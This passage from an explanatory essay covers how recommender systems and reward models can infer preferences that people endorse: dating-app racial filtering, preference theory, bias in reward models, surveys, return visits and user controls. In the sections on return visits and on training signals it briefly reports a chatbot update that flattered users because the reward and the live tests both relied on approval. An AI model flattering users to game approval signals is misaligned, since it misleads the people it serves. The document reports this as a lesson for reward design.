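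Still, many people state such preferences. In the experiment, 569 participants said race had been a factor. On Coffee Meets Bagel, most white men selected white as a preferred ethnicity. Someone who picks "no preference" there has declined an option many others used. The setting also affects whom the app suggests, which gives people more reason to answer honestly than an anonymous survey does. The woman who complained to customer service had even less reason to pretend, because she was asking for different matches.

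A statement such as "race doesn't matter to me" can express an aim the person wants to live by, as well as a prediction of their likes. Kang's data could disprove the prediction but not the aim, which may be sincere, just as a smoker can sincerely want to stop.

Reflection has its own problems. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's answers depend on how a question is framed. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A user who has spent a year choosing among people of one race might therefore come to prefer that race and give sincere reasons for it. If asked then, the user would endorse a preference that the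 app had helped to create.

### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden took this doubt further in 2016. They criticised a common approach in behavioural economics that treats a person as a rational chooser with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that introduces errors. On this approach, an economist can remove the errors to find what the person really wants. They saw no psychological evidence that such an inner chooser exists.

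A standard example in this debate is a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. The customer may have all the facts and reason correctly, but find cake more tempting when it is closer. If so, perfect reasoning would not reveal whether the customer "really" prefers cake or fruit.

Moving the photo in Ma and Gajos's experiment changed people's choices, which again raises the question of which preference is a person's own. Ma and Gajos treat the choices made with the photo last as closer to people's explicit preferences. That is fair, since participants said race was unimportant to them, but their saying so doesn't prove that the new layout revealed their true preferences.

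The criticism is stronger against claims to have found a complete, consistent set of preferences than against a narrower claim about one influence. A person can have no fixed ranking of potential partners and still be sure they don't want an app to sort those partners by race. The narrower claim requires only that this one judgement be reasonably stable, which researchers could check by asking again later and in different words.

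### Paternalism and the people who go unseen

If an app changes whom people see because it disapproves of their choices, users can fairly call it paternalistic. The worry is serious in dating, where people have good reason to want strangers to stay out of their decisions. A company that claims to know a user's true desires can use that claim to justify almost anything. Coffee Meets Bagel overrode a stated wish for the sake of better matches, and an app promoting diversity could override swipes in the same way.

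Hutson, Taft and colleagues at Cornell University reviewed the 25 top-grossing dating apps of autumn 2017 for *Debiasing Desire* (2018), according to HuffPost. They argue that changing the design of apps can reduce discrimination without taking decisions away from users. Ma and Gajos add that no design is neutral, since every app has to put something first. That is true, but it doesn't make every kind of influence equally acceptable. Changing the order of a profile leaves users free to reject anyone, while secretly removing people from their suggestions takes some of those decisions away from them. Taft told HuffPost that users may have no idea an algorithm is limiting their matches by race.

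The Breeze opinion was meant to protect the users whom the app would otherwise show less often, whereas paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. As de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, Dutch equality law leaves individuals free to choose their partners but restricts how companies provide a service. A user may therefore fully endorse a preference for white partners, but this does not give Breeze a right to hide everyone else. The institute also concluded that correcting the disadvantage would not be positive discrimination, because it would only make non-white users' position more equal.

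This argument is particularly strong for dating, where each recommendation affects two people. Agan and colleagues found that Facebook ranked posts higher when they came from friends of the user's own race, and a lower position meant the writer got somewhat less attention. On a dating app that shows only a handful of suggestions a day, a lower position can deprive someone of the chance to meet a partner.

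### Recent definitions for AI

Three recent papers try to define endorsement in a way that AI designers could use. Brown builds on Frankfurt and argues that people are more authentic when they act on desires they understand and endorse. Clicks and viewing time don't reveal which desires a user endorses, so Brown wants recommender systems to explain their recommendations and let users control them.

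One of Brown's examples shows why users need explanations. The system shows Farah, a progressive Muslim, content aimed at conservative Muslim women because of where she lives, but she concludes that her own behavior must resemble theirs. The woman on Coffee Meets Bagel could have made a similar mistake by assuming that her suggestions came from her own likes, when they may have come from the preferences of Arab men. However, complex models are hard to explain, and Brown acknowledges that many users ignore the controls they already have.

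Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which record what a person cares about and why, not just which option they chose. In one method they describe, a chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a meaningful choice, and looks for criteria they value as ends, not as means to something else. A dating app using this method might learn that a user who seems to prefer their own race is looking for someone who shares their language or religion. It could then search for people of any race who do.

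The paper also suggests how to distinguish a change people would endorse from drift. For example, a new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. However, the framework aims to separate values from signals such as tastes and fads, and physical attraction is largely a taste. People would not want an app to match them on values alone. According to the paper, work on such models is still mostly theoretical.

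Kanwal and Tran give the most formal definition. They write τ for everything that happens over a period and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end of it. Reflective endorsement requires that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how much the person, looking back, would have preferred a readily available alternative, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. A user who regrets a year of similar matches would give a high D.

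By itself, this condition rewards a system for changing people until they are satisfied. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit the system's influence. At each step, they measure the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The sum of these distances must not exceed a fixed limit.

Suppose a user's preference for partners of their own race is measured from 0 to 1. It would have stayed at 0.2 without the app, but the app raises it by 0.03 a week for ten weeks, to 0.5. The weekly distances from 0.2 are 0.03, 0.06 and so on up to 0.30, which add up to 1.65. If the limit on this total is 1, the app exceeds it even if the user has no regrets.

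An app that reduced a user's prejudice from 0.5 to 0.2 at the same rate would break the limit too. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing preferences encode discrimination. They leave open how to measure regret and set the budget. Designers who use the definition must still make the value judgements themselves and state them as numbers.

### What should the app do?

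A hypothetical user selects "no preference" and then sees 500 people of their own race and 500 others. The user likes 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, a gap too large to attribute to chance. None of these thinkers wrote about this case, but their positions suggest different instructions.

| Position | What the app should do |
|---|---|
| Samuelson | Rank people by the user's swipes and ignore the setting |
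| Sen | Find out why the user passes people over before drawing conclusions |
| Frankfurt | Ask whether the user wants race to influence their choices, and discount it if not |
| Harsanyi | Correct any mistaken beliefs, then follow what the user would choose after careful thought |
| Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden | Stop looking for a true preference, offer a wide range of people and let the user choose |
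| Brown | Explain the suggestions and let the user change how the app makes them |
| Edelman and colleagues | Ask what the user cares about in a partner and match on that |
| Kanwal and Tran | Check whether the user later stands by the results, and limit how far the app shifts their preferences |

Under most of these instructions, the app could tell the user about the gap and ask what they want done about it. It could say that they have liked people of their own race more often and offer to ignore this in future suggestions. Their answer would be better evidence of what they endorse than either the original setting or the swipes, because they would know how they had swiped and have to live with the result. It would not be proof, since they might still be embarrassed or change their mind. The app could ask again after a few months of the new suggestions.

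Even Samuelson's approach doesn't support what Coffee Meets Bagel did with new users. A new user hasn't swiped on anyone yet, and other people's choices don't reveal her preferences. The app could have avoided much of the trouble by splitting the "no preference" option into "I don't mind whom you send" and "please send me a mixture", which is what the Arab woman had meant.

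## Inferring endorsed preferences: limits and methods

A dating app that shows users how they have swiped, and asks what they want done about it, gets evidence that the swipes don't contain. A mathematical argument explains why it needs that evidence. Let R stand for a person's values and p for their way of choosing, including their haste, habits and mistakes. Their behaviour, π, is what this way of choosing produces from those values:

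π = p(R)

An observer can't determine a person's preferences (R) from their behavior (π) alone, because many combinations of preferences and ways of choosing (p) produce the same behavior. The Quickflix customer who left a documentary on the shelf may prefer action films and choose sensibly, or may prefer documentaries and choose impatiently, and both explanations predict the same rentals.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

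When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that this rule doesn't pick out the right pair. Three absurd explanations fit any behaviour at all:

- The person chooses perfectly, and all they value is doing exactly what they did at each moment.
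- The person gets everything backwards, and hates doing exactly what they did.
- The person has no values and acts by reflex.

All three are very short. Anyone who already has a description of the behaviour can write each of them down by adding a line. The believable explanation, with real values and a list of human weaknesses, can't be much shorter than this, because it is enough to work out the behaviour and so must contain at least as much information. If K is the length of the shortest description and c and c′ are small constants, then

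K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + c

K(believable pair) ≥ K(π) − c′

The believable pair probably takes longer to describe, because the description must also separate the person's values from their mistakes. Favouring simpler explanations therefore gives no reason to choose it, and more observations of the same behaviour don't change this.

People work out what others want every day, but they do it by starting from assumptions about how people think, for example that someone who curses after dropping a glass did not mean to drop it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that an AI system needs some too. It doesn't follow that values are impossible to learn, or that a real system would settle on one of the absurd pairs.

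Reward models contain a normative assumption, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats people as choosing what they value, apart from random errors. A consistent bias, such as a preference for the answer on the left, isn't random, so the formula counts it as a value.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes how this difficulty arises in practice. Developers train an algorithm to predict behaviour, but they want to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's opinion. To infer the mental state from the behaviour, they need a theory of how the mental state produces it.

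They compare clicks to sonar echoes. A submarine's crew times an echo and converts that time into a distance using the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salt. An echo that returns after two seconds means the object is 1,500 metres away if sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, but 1,450 metres away if it travels at 1,450. Timing the echo more precisely can't show which speed is right. Interpreting clicks also requires an assumption, about how preferences lead to clicks, but this is easier to miss because clicks seem to show preferences directly.

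The paper's main example is an imaginary smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist crisps and has dealt with this by buying only a few small bags. The pantry's records show that every bag gets eaten, so it orders larger ones. Its predictions are very accurate, and better data would only raise the probability it assigns to the owner finishing the bag.

The same gap exists in expert work. Developers usually train X-ray-reading software on radiologists' diagnoses, because data on the patient's actual condition is rarely available. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. If so, software that perfectly predicts radiologists' diagnoses will reproduce the errors they make when tired. Developers could correct for this by recording how long each radiologist had been working, but the researchers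 knew of no system that accounted for fatigue, and the data sets typically don't include working hours.

The paper, like the model of video watching, equates a person's preferences with their more deliberate choices. Some of the philosophers discussed earlier would dispute this. Anyone who builds a reward model has to take a position on the question, even if only by default.

### A reward model with a status term

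Suppose people compare pairs of answers to medical questions, each shown with its author's job title. A reward model scores each answer as

score = q + (w + b)·t

where q is the quality of the answer and t is 1 if the author is a professor and 0 if not. The title's effect has two parts. The weight w is what the person believes a professor's title deserves, and b is whatever the title adds or removes through a bias the person would reject.

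When two answers are equally good, the professor's answer wins 69% of the votes. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a total weight of 0.80 for the professor's title, but it can't separate that weight into its components.

| Explanation | w | b | Professor's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title is useful evidence | 0.8 | 0 | 69% |
| People defer to rank and would rather not | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |
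| Some of each | 0.3 | 0.5 | 69% |
| People respect the title but resent professors | 1.0 | −0.2 | 69% |

More votes can't determine which of the four rows is correct, yet the rows lead to different rankings. If a nurse's answer is better than the professor's by 0.5, the raw votes still put the professor's answer ahead by 0.3. The nurse's answer should lead by 0.5 if the title deserves no weight, or by 0.2 if it deserves 0.3.

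Three kinds of added evidence could help, and each depends on an assumption of its own.

**Hiding the title.** Without titles, equally good answers would each win half the votes, and the nurse's better answer would win 62%. Arena similarly hides the names of the chatbots. But hiding the title removes w along with b, so it gives the right scores only if the title deserves no weight and people judge everything else as they did before. The first condition is doubtful for medical questions, because most readers can't check a dose and a title is some evidence of whether to trust it.

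**Slowing the choice.** Suppose the same people judge again with plenty of time, and the professor's share falls to 57%, a weight of 0.3. We can conclude that 0.3 is w and the lost 0.5 was bias only if we assume that time removes the bias and leaves the person's real view. Time might instead leave a deep prejudice untouched, or give people a chance to invent reasons for it. Kleinberg and colleagues also point to evidence that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones where the surroundings are predictable and people have had practice.

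**Asking.** Researchers could tell voters that they chose the professor 69% of the time when the answers were equally good, and ask how much the title should count. Of the three methods, only this one addresses endorsement directly. It relies on people answering honestly, understanding the question and being likely to give the same answer next month. Researchers would also have to convert an answer such as "a little" into a number, perhaps by asking how much worse a professor's answer would have to be before voters would choose the nurse's.

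If the slow choices give 0.3 and most people say the title should count a little, the row with some of each becomes the most plausible. If they instead say it should count for nothing, either the extra time did not remove all the bias or people are giving the answer they think sounds respectable, and the researchers can then investigate which.

In real data, the suspect feature is rarely labelled, and options usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice doesn't show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that describes in ordinary language what a preference model has inferred and lets people edit the description, which made the model more accurate. A voter who reads "you prefer answers by professors" can keep the statement or delete it. Voters can do this only for patterns that the model has detected and that are described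 in words they understand.

### Ranking a feed by stated values

The tool by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a remedy for X's feed, asks users for their preferences and applies them to a whole feed. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values, and the user gives each value a weight, which can be negative. If a user gives caring a weight of 2 and achievement a weight of −1, a post with 3 points for caring and 1 for achievement scores 5. A boast about a promotion, with 3 points for achievement and none for caring, scores −3.

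Two experiments tested this on people's own X feeds, with 141 and 250 participants. In one, the weights came from a questionnaire about values. In the other, people set the weights themselves and watched their feed change as they did. Participants then saw the new ranking beside X's own, without labels, and tried to identify the one built on their values.

They could tell the two apart, but this became harder as the ranking combined more values, until the difficulty levelled off. The rankings were also very different. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.06. The two rankings therefore agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random orders.

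These results show that the system can preserve stated values well enough for people to recognise them in a feed. That is necessary for giving people a feed they want, but not sufficient. Someone who values tradition may correctly pick out the feed full of it and still find it dull. The participants also judged the feeds only in an experiment, so the results don't show whether they would keep such a feed for months.

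The method is expensive for the platform, which has to label every post, and it asks users to think about 19 values that partly conflict, which many won't do. The system can instead learn the weights users give these values from their behaviour, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues allow, but those weights would have the problem that stated values were meant to avoid, since behaviour can reflect preferences people would not endorse. The researchers also recognise that a platform or a government could set the weights for everyone.

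People may also state values that are more respectable than the ones they hold. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* tried to reduce this bias by asking people to arrange a news feed for an invented person rather than for themselves. The 20 participants said they wanted high-quality news but had often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They built feeds that were higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and they found the feeds they built more satisfying. However, the study included only people with this gap between stated preferences and behaviour, and people may choose worthier reading for someone else than they would want themselves.

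### Keeping the engagement that predicts stated wishes

Platforms cannot ask users about every post. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) notes that platforms already use some surveys and user controls, but that their scarcity limits how much they can contribute. A common compromise is to ask a few users and use their answers to decide which kinds of behaviour to trust as evidence of what people endorse.

Suppose a survey asks people about posts they have just seen, and 40% of the time they say they want more like them. The figure rises to 75% for posts they liked and 45% for posts they looked at for a long time, but falls to 25% for political posts they replied to. A recommender could then give likes a large positive weight, long looks a tiny positive weight, and political replies a negative weight. YouTube's valued watchtime and Meta's survey-trained model for Reels use survey answers in a similar way.

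Using survey responses to train a model that predicts satisfaction from behaviour assumes that a behaviour means the same thing for people who answer and people who don't. Suppose 2% of viewers respond and 80% of them are satisfied, but only 50% of the rest are. The true satisfaction rate is 50.6%, but a model trained on the responses would estimate 80%. Testing its predictions on answers held back from training, as YouTube does, can't reveal the error, because those answers come from the same 2%. To detect it, a platform would have to pay a random sample of viewers to respond and compare their answers with the volunteers'.

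The connection can also break after the platform starts to rely on it. If likes carry a large weight, creators will beg for them, and a like will then be weaker evidence of what the viewer wants. The survey therefore has to continue for as long as the recommender runs. It also has to include posts the recommender would not have chosen, because otherwise nobody will find out which posts the recommender is wrongly leaving out. Even a perfect version of this method infers only survey answers, which people may give in two seconds before watching the next video.

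### Learning from return visits

Return visits can be measured for every user, including people who ignore surveys. They also have some theoretical support. In the model of video watching, the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a return is a considered judgment of the previous visits. The streaming experiment by Zou and colleagues, in which returns rose while time on the platform mostly fell, is consistent with this.

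The model assumes that people return to an app because they found it useful, which fails if they also open it from impulse or habit. ChatGPT's HH version is evidence against the assumption, because it flattered users and also did well on daily returns. Suppose that, of 100 users, feed A brings back 50 who found it useful and 10 who return from habit, while feed B brings back 30 who found it useful and 35 who return from habit. Feed B has more returning users, 65 to 60, but was useful to far fewer of them. Asking a small sample of users why they opened the app would reveal the difference, as would turning off notifications for a random group and seeing who still returns.

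Some people also stop using a product because it worked. A couple who met through a dating app both stop using it, so a recommender trained on return visits would learn to avoid such matches.

Whether users return is a slow and imprecise signal. A person may see 200 posts before deciding whether to come back, and that single decision can't show which posts mattered. To detect a rise in the return rate from 50% to 50.5% with reasonable confidence, a company needs about 160,000 users for each version it compares. A company with a large feed can compare two versions this way, but it can't judge individual posts.

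### Reward models built from reflective dialogue

If careful judgements are scarce, another option is to get more out of each one. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a separate reward model for each person from a conversation. Their system works in four steps:

1. It groups examples of an AI agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the person a typical one from each group. The person says what is right or wrong with each.
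2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. The person accepts or rejects these, and can start again if their view has changed.
3. The system finds the example it is least certain about and asks the person to judge that too.
4. A language model reads the entire conversation and uses it to judge new examples.

In the main study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched an agent pick apples on a small grid where other agents owned some of the orchards. They then said what counted as respectful behaviour. Nine others decided whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident. Everyone then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used some of these to test the reward models. A comparison system received examples with explanations but no reflective dialogue, and ordinary neural networks learned from up to 30 of each person's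 labels.

| Reward model | Respectful agent | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples, no dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network, 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network, everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The scores for the respectful agent give equal weight to both kinds of behaviour, so guessing would get 50%. The network trained on everyone's pooled labels did no better than guessing because people disagreed about what counted as respectful. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while others combined seven features. Pooling labels worked well for the self-driving car, where people agreed more.

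The dialogue took 16 minutes on average for the agent and 18 for the car. At the speed people worked in the car study, 30 labels would take about 7 minutes, less than half as long, and plain labelling beat the dialogue by 14 percentage points. For respect, 30 labels would take about 8 minutes, but labelling predicted people's judgements less well than the dialogue did. Reflective dialogue therefore seems most useful where people differ and a concept is hard to define. The car study had only nine participants, and the dialogue's advantage over explained examples in that study could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. Both studies used GPT-3.5, an old model, and a current one might gain more from the conversation.

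The accuracy figures are also an imperfect measure of how well the reward models predict reflective judgements. People labelled one test scenario every 14 to 16 seconds, so the models were predicting quick judgements, although people made them just after thinking the subject over.

The participants also made these judgements after the system had suggested features to them, and several said the suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If the system suggests that collecting rubbish is respectful and the person agrees, the reward model will predict that person's later labels better, partly because the suggestion helped shape those labels. Blair and colleagues see such changes as people working out their values. That may be right, but different suggestions might have led the same people to different conclusions. Repeating the conversations with randomly varied suggestions would show how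 much people's answers depend on them.

People may not have definite preferences to report. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help users construct their preferences, not just draw them out. The better an agent does this, the more it influences which preferences users end up with.

### Written descriptions in place of clicks

A written description takes less effort than a dialogue and can cover thousands of items at once. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared written profiles of people's preferences with records of which items they had interacted with. For users with little history, the profiles gave much better predictions than collaborative filtering, the standard method of recommending what similar users chose, and they remained competitive as the history grew. A language model could also convert each profile into a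 short table of features with little loss. Combining the profiles, tables and interaction records gave the best predictions.

A text profile can state the reason for a preference. A record of ten war films doesn't show whether someone likes history or explosions, but a sentence can. A person can also read a text profile and correct it, which nobody can do with a list of numbers inside a model. These advantages depend on the person writing or checking the profile. A profile that a language model writes from a click history will describe the clicks, including the ones the person regrets.

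More accurate prediction doesn't establish what people endorse either. The combined method was the most accurate because it used the interaction records as well as the text, so a developer who wants the highest accuracy will keep both, along with any bias in the records.

A recommender may also fail to act on a clear description. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing a written profile changes the recommendations as intended. The edits often worked, but they failed for some topics because the model lacked the world knowledge to recognise the relevant items. A user who sees no change could easily conclude that the platform is ignoring them.

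### Facebook's plain-language controls

On 13 October 2026 Meta introduced controls of this kind on Facebook. As Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, users can add or remove topics from the list of interests the system has inferred, or type what they want into a chatbot prompt. If they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. The changes take effect immediately in the main feed and Reels.

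The follow-up question is an improvement on the "Not interested" button alone. A click could mean that the user dislikes the subject, the author or the tone, or has already seen the post. An answer in the user's own words narrows down the reason while they still remember it.

But an instruction is only part of the system's evidence. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta combines users' requests with its existing signals, which raises the question of what happens when a request conflicts with later behaviour. Trattner describes someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness.

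Suppose this person asks for fewer medical videos, and the system subtracts 2 points from the score of each one but adds 0.4 points back every time they watch one to the end. After five such videos the request has no effect, even though the person may have watched them out of fear. Meta hasn't published numbers like these, so the example shows only how a system that weighs instructions against behaviour can gradually cancel an instruction without notifying anyone.

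Trattner proposes giving each request a clear scope and duration. A month's pause should last a month, even if the person reads one related article, while a vaguer "show less" can adapt to what they do. On Threads, another Meta app, a public "Dear Algo" post already changes the feed for a fixed three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That suits a temporary interest, such as a football tournament, better than a lasting decision to stop reading about illness.

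Following instructions rigidly can also go wrong, because people forget what they asked for. Someone who requested marathon training videos may injure a knee and skip every one without thinking to change the settings. Their behaviour is then better evidence of what they want than their request. When behaviour and a request conflict, the safest response is to ask whether the request still stands and keep following it until the person answers.

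Controls do not help people who never open them, as Trattner acknowledges, and those people still need a decent default. The platform could base that default on answers from a paid random sample, which is likely to be fairer than basing it on requests from the few who enjoy adjusting settings.

### Which signals should train a reward model

These results suggest using different signals for training and for checking. Some are good enough to serve as the training reward. Others are more useful for finding errors in that reward, and they lose much of that usefulness once a model trains on them. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows the danger of relying on the same kind of signal for both purposes. Its new training reward and its live test both relied on users' approval, so flattery could raise both scores.

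| Signal | Suggested use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements made with time and the relevant facts | Train | Closest to endorsement, though scarce |
| A person's instructions about their own feed | Train, for that person only | They state an aim, within a scope and duration |
| Quick ratings | Train after correction | Plentiful, and often sound when the quality is easy to see |
| Likes, clicks and viewing time | Train only where they predict survey answers | Their meaning varies with the item and the layout |
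| Return visits and total time | Diagnose | They can't separate benefit from habit |
| Gaze, pauses and mouse movement | Diagnose | They can find uncertain votes, which people can then reconsider |

Training a whole reward model on careful judgements would be too expensive, but correcting a known bias takes far fewer of them. In the example of the professor's title, millions of quick votes gave the title a total weight of 0.80. Suppose a developer collects 500 careful judgements on pairs of equally good answers in which only one author is a professor, and the professor wins 57% of them. The estimated weight is 0.3, with a margin of error of about 0.18, which rules out both 0 and 0.8. If the voters, once they know about the effect, also say the title should count a little, the developer can subtract 0.5 from the score of every professor's answer and keep everything else the model learned from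 the quick votes.

This is like Arena's adjustment for style, except that people's considered judgement determines how much to subtract, rather than a general decision that the feature shouldn't count. It works only for features that someone has thought to check. To find the others, the developer also needs to collect careful judgements on randomly chosen pairs and look for what the reward model's mistakes have in common.

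Such corrections are possible only if the data include how people made each judgement. Most preference data sets could record the following at little cost:

- what the person saw, including names, photographs, layout and the order of the options
- the exact question, since "which is better?" and "which do you prefer?" can get different answers
- how long they took, and how many judgements they had already made that day
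- whether they checked any facts, and what reason they gave
- whether they gave the same answer when asked again later
- how many people saw the question and didn't respond, and what is known about them

The radiology data don't show how long the radiologists had been working, so nobody can separate the diagnoses they made while tired from the rest. Detailed records also reveal a lot about the people who provide them, so raters should know what a developer is recording and be able to refuse anything the task doesn't require.
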